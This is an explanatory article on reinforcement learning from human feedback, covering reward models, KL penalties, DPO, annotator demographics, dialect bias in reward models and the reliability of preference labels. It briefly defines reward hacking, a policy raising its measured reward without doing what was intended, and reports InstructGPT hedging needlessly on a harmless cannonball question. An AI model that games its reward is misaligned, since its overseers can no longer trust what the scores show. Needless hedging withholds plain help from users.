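# Noisy and unrepresentative human annotators in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and learning from users instead

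## How does a choice between two answers become a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training generative models, such as the language models behind chatbots, on human judgements of their output. People compare answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer and gives each one a numerical score. The generative model is then trained to produce answers that score well. Most of the people comparing answers are annotators (also called raters), whom a company pays or recruits to stand in for the users. They usually did not ask the questions themselves. If they are careless or want different things from the users, this affects the scores and, through them, the finished model. Some researchers and companies therefore try to learn from users directly, using the ratings they give and what they do with the answers.

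The modern form of the method dates from 2017, before it was applied to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted simulated robots and Atari-playing programs to learn tasks for which nobody could write down a good reward. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and about an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. A program that learns by trial and error may need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone can score, so the reward model did the scoring and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions.

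Five years later, a team at OpenAI applied the same idea to GPT-3, a language model that could continue a text but often ignored instructions. The team hired about 40 contractors and called the resulting model InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The contractors compared the two models' answers to prompts from OpenAI's customers, who did not judge the answers themselves. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

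### One prompt, two answers

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The person comparing the answers preferred GPT-4's.

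The training data contains the prompt, the two answers and a preference label, which marks the answer the person chose. It doesn't include the reason for the choice. Perhaps the person knew that Zuma had left office, liked the caution, or simply thought a full sentence looked better than a bare name. Distinguishing between these explanations in training requires many other labels.

By this point the generative model has usually gone through two stages of training. In pre-training it learned to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, and in supervised fine-tuning it learned to imitate answers that people wrote for the purpose (InstructGPT's set held about 13,000 prompts). Comparisons come next because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu and colleagues point out. Ranking several answers at once also yields many comparisons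 per prompt. Ouyang and colleagues had each contractor rank four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. They trained their reward model on about 33,000 prompts.

The reward model itself is typically a language model whose final output layer the developers have replaced with one that produces a single number. A prompt and an answer go in, and a score r comes out. To fit these scores to people's choices, the developers need a rule that connects the two, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

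P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so equal scores give 50%. Solving the formula for the score gap gives ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the preference rate. If annotators choose GPT-4's answer 75% of the time, the odds are three to one, and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. A 90% preference implies a gap of about 2.20, and a 99% preference about 4.60. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

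The scores have no natural zero. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves every predicted preference the same, so a score of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to that prompt. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

Fitting the reward model means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each label has a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the answer the annotator chose. The loss is 0.29 if the chosen answer scores 1.10 higher than the other, and 1.39 if it scores 1.10 lower. Suppose 100 annotators judge the two South African answers and 75 pick GPT-4's. Widening the gap beyond 1.10 lowers the loss on those 75 labels but raises the loss on the other 25 by more, and the total loss is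 lowest at 1.10.

Few datasets contain a hundred judgments of the same pair, so the reward model has to combine information from similar pairs. Liu and colleagues show how this works in the simplest case, where the score is a weighted sum of the answer's features. Fitting the weights is then an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. If the chosen answer is consistently the one with a caveat, and nothing else in the data explains the choices, caveats get a positive weight, whatever the annotators' reasons were.

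### From scores to a tuned model

From here on the process needs no annotators until the next round of data collection. Ouyang and colleagues took about 31,000 prompts without any labels, let the policy (the usual name for the generative model under training) write an answer to each, had the reward model score it, and adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The objective has two parts:

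maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy π writes to it, and π_ref is the model from which tuning started. The first term is the expected reward, and the second is a penalty for moving away from π_ref. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under π divided by its probability under π_ref. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. The number β sets the size of the penalty per unit of divergence.

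The penalty is needed because the reward model is an approximation that is decent only for the kind of text it was fitted on. Without the penalty, the policy can drift toward bad answers that score well. This is reward hacking, or raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The penalty also keeps some variety in the answers.

The objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's original probability is multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results are rescaled to sum to one. This multiplies the odds between any two answers by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. If the starting model produces the two South African answers equally often and the gap is 1.10, then with β = 1 the tuned model produces them at three to one, the same ratio as the annotators' choices. The ratio is nine to one with β = 0.5 and about 59,000 to one with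 β = 0.1, at which point the answer that a quarter of the annotators preferred almost never appears. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it can still turn a moderate majority among annotators into near-uniformity in the model, to an extent that depends on the β the engineers choose.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged this solution so that the policy's probabilities serve as the reward. The same preference labels can then train the policy without a separate reward model. Their method (DPO) makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model, and adjusts the policy most for pairs it currently orders wrongly.

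### What the procedure assumes about people

Both routes model the annotator in the same way. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe this modeled annotator as a person whose wishes fit some reward function and whose feedback reflects that function plus random noise. The standard use of this model assumes that the annotator has a preference between the two answers, that the label records it, that errors are random, and that one score fits everybody.

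None of these is obviously true. Christiano and colleagues let their contractors mark two clips as equally good or impossible to compare, and discarded the incomparable pairs. An interface that requires a winner will collect a label even when the annotator has no preference. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* adds that preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular in complicated cases. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences.

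The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that wrong choices become rarer as the gap between the two answers' scores grows. At a gap of 4.60, only one label in a hundred should go to the worse answer. But people also misclick on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any response was purely random. Under that assumption, at least 5% of choices should be wrong, however obvious the right one is. The formula also gives each answer a single score, so a 75% preference produces the same gap whether every annotator wavers or a quarter of them firmly disagree with the rest.

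Labels can mislead in three ways that need different remedies, though discussions of "noisy" annotators often treat them as one problem. One is label noise, which is error that does not consistently favour any kind of answer. For example, a tired annotator might mean to click the answer on the left but click the one on the right. The next slip is as likely to go the other way, so collecting more labels helps.

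Systematic bias is error that consistently favours some feature. For example, an annotator paid by the item may skim two answers and assume the longer one is more thorough. If the other annotators on the team do the same, collecting ten times as many labels from them will only reinforce the reward model's tendency to score longer answers higher.

Unrepresentative annotators have preferences that differ, as a group, from those of the people the model serves. A team in their twenties might prefer a breezy explanation of how a pension works, while the retired people who use the service would have picked the plain one. Each label can still accurately record what the annotator liked. A single label doesn't show whether it reflects an error, an unrepresentative preference, or neither, so identifying these problems requires looking at many labels and at who gave them.

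### Judgements and behaviour

Everything so far concerns explicit feedback, a judgement that somebody gives on purpose, and users can give it as well as annotators. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT showed him two answers and asked which he preferred, and another from a research demo with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one answer without comparing it to another. The Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one answer's score from another's, so developers who want to train directly on thumbs need a method designed for ratings of single answers.

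Implicit feedback is evidence about an answer's quality that a developer infers from behaviour not meant as a rating. A user who rephrases the same request was probably unhappy with the reply, and one who keeps a suggested edit probably found it useful, but both inferences are quite uncertain. Some behaviour is hard to classify as implicit or explicit feedback. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures for each request, and according to Lambert the companies use users' selections to tune their models. Each selection has the same form as any other preference label, but the user may have been choosing a picture to keep rather than rating the model.

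### What human labels still do in 2026

Human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward. In AI feedback, a language model compares the answers. With verifiable rewards, the reward comes from a program that checks the output, for example by matching the final answer to a mathematics problem, rather than from anyone's preference. Progress on reasoning tasks has relied heavily on such checks. But no program can confirm that a letter of condolence has the right tone, and Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, observe that many realistic language tasks are hard to equip with a reliable checker. They see a growing reliance on RLHF for that reason.

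AI feedback can be used for such tasks, and it is cheap. In *Lecture 7* of his course, Lambert estimates that one human preference costs $1 to $10 or more, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. He also passes on a rule of thumb from early debates about the two, that human data are "high-noise, low-bias" and AI preference data are the reverse. Here "low-bias" means less biased than AI judges, not unbiased. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026), which combines a small set of human labels with a larger set of AI ones, goes further and defines bias as any difference between the AI judge's preferences and human preferences. That definition makes human labels the standard, so any flaws in them become part of the target.

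The mix of human and AI preference data used to train current commercial models is not public. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they do it. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning", which would cover both human and AI judgements. Lambert finds that AI-written examples have largely replaced human ones in supervised fine-tuning, but that the picture for preferences is mixed, since academic studies often find AI labels about as good as human ones while the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Even a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 for some six weeks of judgements from workers the vendor has assembled.

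## Who are the annotators, and whose preferences does the reward model learn?

OpenAI found the InstructGPT contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, and tested them before hiring. Candidates flagged sensitive passages (those likely to provoke strong negative feelings, such as sexual or political content), ranked several answers to the same prompt, and wrote their own answers to sensitive prompts. Ouyang and colleagues did the flagging and ranking themselves too, and measured how often each candidate's labels matched theirs. The rough cut-offs were 75% agreement on both tasks and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. OpenAI could not legally hire people by demographic criteria, so it instead asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

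A candidate can disagree with the researchers out of carelessness or conviction, and an agreement score doesn't distinguish the two. Suppose half the pairs in the test have an obviously better answer and the other half depend on taste. A careful candidate with unusual tastes might match the researchers on 90% of the clear pairs and 40% of the rest, which averages to 65%, and fail. A sloppier candidate who shares the researchers' tastes might match them on 80% of all the pairs and pass. If only a fifth of the pairs depended on taste, the careful candidate would also reach 80% and pass. So such a test removes more dissent when more of its questions are contested, and OpenAI deliberately filled one part with sensitive material. The test can still help screen out people who answer at random, since they would match the researchers on only about half of the pairs.

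This kind of screening is common. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the method, lists agreement with experts as one of two standard criteria, along with agreement among annotators. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that whether such screening is a mistake depends on the annotators' role. If they extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, it makes sense to hire people who agree with the designers. If they supply evidence, they need expertise for questions of fact, and must be a good sample of a community for questions about what it thinks. If they have some authority over how the system behaves because they represent the public, a test of agreement with the designers excludes people for holding the views they were supposed to bring. Coyne finds that published work mixes these roles, usually implicitly.

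OpenAI's screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a second group, which OpenAI hired from the same vendors without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. If screening had narrowed the range of opinion, one would expect the screened group to agree more. This isn't a clean experiment, since the two groups had different jobs in the project, and people who resemble each other will agree without any test. But it suggests that the vendors' pool may have shaped the labels at least as much as the screening did.

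Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary demographic survey. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, one was over 55, and nine in ten had a university degree. Two years earlier, OpenAI had used the judgments of a quite different group in place of its users' judgments. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports a similar survey of 21 people who had labelled summaries for the company, and that group leaned White and American.

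### Contractors who read real conversations

These surveys are now out of date, and little has replaced them. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of how developers document this part of their work, found no further information about annotators for GPT-4 or its successors.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article for the technology news site 404 Media, is the best recent description of annotators' work. It draws on leaked internal instruction guides, Slack channels and real user prompts. Cox reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read what people type into ChatGPT. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads a real prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation around it. They then summarise what the user seems to want, and rate and critique several generated answers. According to the documents, contractors steer ChatGPT away from sycophancy and from presenting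 itself as a person. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

The contractors on InstructGPT could not see the context in which a prompt was written. Those on Project Lily sometimes see a summary of what the user has used ChatGPT for before, and occasionally where the user lives. That could help a lot with a request such as "make it sound less formal this time". But the statement of what the user wants is still the contractor's guess, and if it is wrong, the ratings that follow reward answers to the wrong request. The extra context also puts users' privacy at risk. OpenAI hides usernames and filters the text, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through, and some of the users had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation private.

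A few hundred contractors therefore judge answers on behalf of more than 900 million users, and outsiders don't know who most of these contractors are. Researchers have had to work around this by asking many kinds of people which answers they prefer or by testing finished reward models.

### How much do preferences differ between groups?

The South African example came from PRISM, one of the few datasets that link each rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. They drew samples meant to match the census in age, ethnicity and gender for Britain and the United States, and ran 33 smaller studies in other countries. All participants spoke English, and the sample as a whole was still disproportionately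 White, Western and educated.

Most participants held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something tied to their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Participants therefore judged answers to their own questions, unlike the InstructGPT contractors.

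Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by how often each beat the others, then repeated the ranking for parts of the sample. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall. A small Llama model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven among those from Africa. Rankings also varied with the subject. A model called Zephyr did well on controversial topics but not in free conversation, and Claude 2 did the reverse. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. When the team drew random samples of 100 people, the results were so noisy that support spread almost evenly over the top ten models.

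Their next experiment is closer to the annotator's job. Small groups of participants chose a model for everybody, the one the group rated highest, and the experiment measured how the wider population had rated it. In the American data, 100 men chose worse for the population than 100 people from the representative sample did. A group of 100 White participants appeared to choose slightly better for the population, but non-White participants were worse off. A company that tracked only average satisfaction would have counted the all-White panel as an improvement.

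*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), a larger study, found that model rankings varied more with age than with politics or ethnicity. Its 23,404 participants, from Britain and the United States, talked to two anonymous models at once and then chose between them. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans under 35 and second among Britons under 35, but fifth and tenth, respectively, among those aged 55 and over. Only one of the contractors in OpenAI's survey was over 55.

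These numbers deserve some caution because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny change in preference can move a model several places. All three researchers also work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and has a commercial interest in showing that careful recruitment matters. However, their statistical model estimates the effects of age, ethnicity and politics together, which makes it less likely that political differences between age groups explain the age gap.

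### Whose preferences do finished reward models match?

A reward model can favour a group by agreeing more often with its members' choices, or by giving higher scores to answers associated with the group. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested a range of reward models for both. They looked at nine attributes, including age, gender and ethnicity, and found significant gaps between groups.

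Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, looked at agreement, using opinion polls. One of her tests took 493 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, on subjects such as politics, science and personal relationships. For each question she had a reward model score every possible answer, and turned the scores into shares:

share of answer c = exp(r(c)) / sum of exp(r) over all the answers

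This is the Bradley–Terry rule extended to more than two options. If three answers score 2, 1 and 0, their shares are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Yang compared shares calculated this way with how each of 60 demographic groups had answered. The result ranges from 0, when the two distributions are as far apart as possible, to 1, when they are identical.

She did this for seven public reward models and ran a similar comparison on PRISM. How close the match was depended mostly on the reward model. On PRISM, the match with all participants together ranged from 0.73 for one model to 0.93 for another. But the models ranked the groups in much the same order. On the Pew questions, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The closest match was with people from the American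 South who had less formal education.

That last result is hard to attribute to the annotators if the people who labelled the data for these models resembled OpenAI's graduates. Part of it could be an artefact of the method. A reward model that gives all the answers similar scores produces nearly equal shares, which are closest to those of groups whose members are divided. Groups with strong and uniform opinions would then match every such model badly. That would fit Yang's finding that some religious groups and people with more extreme political views had the poorest match, though she did not test this explanation.

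*Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports both kinds of test for African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada, with its own grammar and sound system. The researchers started with RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each have a better and a worse answer. They rewrote the prompts and answers in AAL using rules that AAL speakers had checked, so that "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?". The rules are meant to preserve the meaning, so the better answer should still be better.

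All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often in AAL than in mainstream English. Their accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at worst, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, somebody asks for help interpreting blood test results. The reward model preferred an answer that warned of its limits and recommended a doctor when the text was in mainstream English, but one that eagerly offered to read the results when it was in AAL.

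On the rule-made texts, the reward models also scored the mainstream version higher than the AAL version, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. This pattern disappeared when the researchers used pairs written by people. Six models then favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAL, and two showed no clear preference. However, the human texts were mostly social media posts without a prompt, while reward models are trained to score responses to prompts. The rule-made texts have a different problem. They contain spellings such as "uploat" for "upload", and a low score for those may have more to do with odd spelling than with the dialect. The drop in accuracy was also measured on the rule-made texts, so it has the same weakness.

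When the prompt was in AAL, all 17 reward models scored replies in mainstream English higher than replies in AAL. A policy trained on such scores would learn to answer AAL speakers in mainstream English. Some of them may prefer that. *Rejected Dialects* cites a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Nobody knows whether the reward models favor mainstream English because of AAL speakers' preferences or because the data contain too little AAL.

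### Annotators, pretrained models and prompts

When an audit finds that a reward model favours some group, the cause may be the annotators, but the model can also inherit associations from the pretrained language model it is built on. *Rejected Dialects* warns that racial biases from pre-training can persist in hidden form after alignment. The similar order of groups across Yang's seven reward models also suggests a shared source, which could be overlapping pre-training text, overlapping preference data, or the measurement problem described above.

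The choice of prompts and answers can produce a gap even if the annotators have no relevant prejudice. *Rejected Dialects* found little African American Language in the preference datasets it examined. A reward model trained on little of the dialect will judge it badly, whoever labelled the data. For most of the InstructGPT project, the customers who supplied the prompts came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. More than 96% of the project's data was in English.

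Annotators' labels also reflect the instructions they were given. OpenAI told its contractors to reward epistemic humility, meaning that an answer should admit what it doesn't know. The finished model sometimes hedged far too much. Asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction was partly responsible. An auditor who compared this model with survey data might conclude that its annotators were unusually cautious, when they had only followed the guide. The same contractors put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the final models, because OpenAI had changed the instructions.

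To isolate the annotators, an experimenter has to change the people and keep everything else the same. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers from a common pool of 1,761, all on gender-related subjects and all generated by a model without safety filters. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. (These percentages come from an ordinal regression, where such figures normally describe odds rather than points on the rating scale.)

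The team then used DPO to tune separate models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, from liberals and conservatives, and from White and Black participants. They repeated this with seven base models. The models tuned on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those tuned on men's. Tuning on liberal rather than conservative ratings, or on White rather than Black ones, raised emotional awareness by nearly 5 points. Tuning on everybody's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by about 24 points relative to no tuning, about seven times the difference between the models tuned on women's and men's ratings.

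This is the clearest evidence here that changing the annotators changes the finished model, because it rules out the pretrained model and the prompts as explanations. The finding that one model was "more emotionally aware" is open to question, because the final scores came from GPT-4o-mini, another language model. The team checked its scores against human experts, who agreed 85% of the time. Black participants had also rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White participants had, so they might not agree that the model tuned on their ratings was less emotionally aware.

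*BA-DPO* (2026) uses a different control, for bias in the pretrained model. It starts with a model that signs its answers with names from each group equally often, so if the tuned model favours one group of names, the preference stage must be responsible. According to the paper, no known public preference dataset both identifies its annotators and contains answers with such gender- or race-coded markers, so outside researchers can't easily run this check on real annotators' work.

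### Do individuals differ more than groups?

Even if all of this is true, demographic audits may miss the main source of variation among annotators. Two women of the same age and politics often disagree about an answer, and for many tasks these differences between individuals may be much larger than the differences between groups.

The data mostly support this. Ali and colleagues measured agreement within each of their groups with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if raters agree perfectly and 0 if they agree no more than by chance. For toxicity, alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44, so disagreement within a group was still 56% to 67% of what chance would produce. Some of this disagreement is carelessness rather than conviction, but either way, a rater's gender, politics or ethnicity doesn't explain most of the variation. PRISM has a smaller example. In one cluster of nearly identical prompts,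 seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists, and their individual preferences still differed.

People may also disagree less about ordinary tasks. When Kirk and colleagues asked people how important it was for a model to be factual, fluent and helpful, the average ratings were between 86 and 89 out of 100. Reflecting the person's own values averaged only 54, with ratings spread widely on both sides. Differences in values between groups should matter little when someone wants a spreadsheet formula, and more when they ask about abortion.

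To test whether the reward model had merely learned the habits of particular contractors, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and predicted the choices of the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of choices correctly for the held-out contractors and 72.4% for the ones they had trained on. The unscreened contractors, who had produced none of the training labels, also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the others. This is good evidence that the labels carried over to other people from the same vendors. Neither test included anyone from outside that pool, so they provide little evidence about the preferences of people outside it.

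Recruitment still matters when individuals differ widely. Their differences partly cancel out if a company hires many people at random from among its users, but a preference held by a group it never hires will be missing however many labels it buys. Large individual differences also make about 40 contractors a small sample. When Kirk and colleagues let panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 representative people choose among 21 finished models, the smaller panels were more likely to pick one that the population liked less. The experiment didn't involve training a new model, but a reward model that depends on a few dozen people runs a similar risk.

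Even a perfectly representative sample of annotators would leave many users with an answer they did not prefer. The most popular model among PRISM's American participants had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite of the up to four models they saw. Ouyang and colleagues considered giving extra weight to the labels of a minority group when a text particularly affects that group, or training models that adapt to different groups. Both would require knowing where annotators disagree. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, so it could not tell whether annotators would have disagreed on them.

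## How reliable is an individual label?

A researcher can check a label by asking a second person to judge the same pair, which measures agreement between annotators, or by asking the same person again later, which measures that person's consistency (often called test–retest reliability). The two checks can give very different results for the same group of annotators.

OpenAI's screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Correcting for the 50% agreement expected by chance, as Krippendorff's alpha and the similar Cohen's kappa do, gives roughly (72.6 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 0.45. Several situations would produce that number. Every pair might have a better answer, which each contractor picks 84% of the time. Or 45% of the pairs might be so clear that everyone agrees, while the contractors guess on the rest. They might also have firm views on the rest and happen to be evenly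 split. If OpenAI had asked everyone again a week later, contractors with firm views would have repeated every choice, while those who make random mistakes or guess would have repeated about 73% of them.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that annotators stayed close to their own earlier ratings but disagreed with each other about what makes two answers similar. They rated the similarity of pairs of answers on a five-point scale, and after a long delay rated some pairs again with the answers in reverse order. No second rating differed from the original by more than one point. Yet agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form.

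Preferences may be less steady, especially weak ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how a chatbot should use what it remembers about someone, ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" labels. Ten people is a tiny sample, but the result deserves a larger test because many preference datasets give slight and strong preferences the same label.

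Averages can be reliable even when single labels are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about the placement of advertisements in chatbot answers, split the labels into random halves, and estimated the preferences from each half. The two sets of estimates matched almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97 out of 1. Under a standard formula from psychometrics, the average of 100 independent labels has a reliability of about 0.98 even if each label has a reliability of only 0.3.

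None of this proves that the labels are valid, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to. Annotators who all pick the longer answer without reading either one will agree perfectly with each other and make the same choices if asked again.

### Labels without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should check whether annotators have preferences at all before working out how to combine them. They start from survey research by the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were close to random. Many apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. When later surveys offered "I don't know" as an option, the results changed sharply. Annotation screens that require annotators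 to pick a winner don't offer that option.

Ghafouri and colleagues call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. Researchers detect non-attitudes by showing the same item again later. One participant in PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations, saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

A constructed preference is one that a person works out on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. The main test is to reword the item without changing its meaning and see whether the answer changes. For example, a treatment with a "90% survival rate" attracts more people than one with a "10% mortality rate". Another PRISM participant scored the same noncommittal chatbot reply about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.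 Such labels still carry some information. Someone who picks answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on that preference can be defensible.

Measurement artifacts come from the task or from how the annotator carried it out. In one case, a chatbot merely repeated the user's message, and the same person scored this 47 once and 1 another time. To detect artifacts, researchers can look for scores that make no sense, or swap the order of two answers and see whether the annotator picks the same position again. Differences in interpretation are harder to detect, because an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative and one who takes it to mean comforting can both be perfectly consistent. Finding these differences requires interviews or a statistical comparison of how different groups respond to the same items.

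A genuine preference should hold up when the question is repeated or reworded, fit the person's other judgements, and predict what they choose. It can still be unsettled, which is how Ghafouri and colleagues classify one PRISM case. In that case, someone gave a chatbot's agreement with a statement about insurrection a score of 63 and then 85.

The recommended remedy depends on what a label reflects: dropping or discounting non-attitudes, asking better questions where people construct their preferences, and repairing the task where it produces artifacts. Only genuine preferences raise the question of whose preferences should count.

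### How often do people contradict themselves?

To estimate how reliable individual labels are, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for near-identical prompts rated by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, about one standard deviation of people's usual shifts. Of 683 pairs, 136 (20%) were inconsistent. A robustness check in the appendix uses the same similarity threshold but has nearly 44,000 pairs, 55% of them inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues do not reconcile the two figures.

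Both probably overstate the problem, because the search matched prompts rather than answers. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. In the other 71, the annotator may have been right to give different scores.

The team then classified, by judgement, the 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same. They counted 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts and 1 genuine but unsettled preference. Because they selected these cases for being inconsistent, the counts don't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine a preference about the content, so a greeting would almost certainly be classified as a non-attitude.

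All 25 non-attitudes concerned pleasantries or factual questions, and only four of the 44 cases involved contested values. This fits poorly with the paper's claim that the failures are common for the value judgements that matter most. It fits better with the idea that people stop paying attention to boring items, although Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks.

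Their other dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. For these, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. For four other pairs, a researcher judged one prompt to be clearly worse, but in about 8% of the paired ratings, people scored the worse prompt more than 15 points lower. The same researcher alone decided which prompts were equivalent, so some of these "errors" may be disagreements with that researcher, though the 100-point difference between the two reactor requests is hard to defend as a considered view.

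### Does filtering remove noise or opinions?

The paper's most striking claim is that removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points. "Inconsistent" has a different meaning here. Nobody rated the same prompt twice in PluriHarms, so the team grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated:

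inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / expected variance of equally many of that person's ratings drawn at random

A value near 1 means that the person's ratings within the theme vary as much as a random selection of their ratings. Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than those above the median. The abstract presents this gap as the effect of filtering, but if the two groups are the same size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the average by about 6.6 points.

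The 18.6% figure for flipped verdicts is also unclear. The team simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking a majority vote, counting any rating above 50 as a vote for harmful. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels drawn from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11. The paper doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. It also doesn't report how many verdicts would change after dropping a random half of the annotators, which would show how much of the effect is due to inconsistency.

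The bigger problem is that this measure can count careful distinctions within a subject as inconsistency. Suppose two people rate five prompts about child safety, and their ratings on other subjects vary about equally. One gives 90, 95, 95, 95 and 100, treating the whole subject as dangerous. The other gives 10, 30, 60, 85 and 95, because some of the questions could come from a worried parent and others probably come from a predator. The second person gets a much higher inconsistency score despite reading the prompts more carefully. A filter based on this score would favour people who judge by topic, which may partly explain why the "consistent" annotators were stricter.

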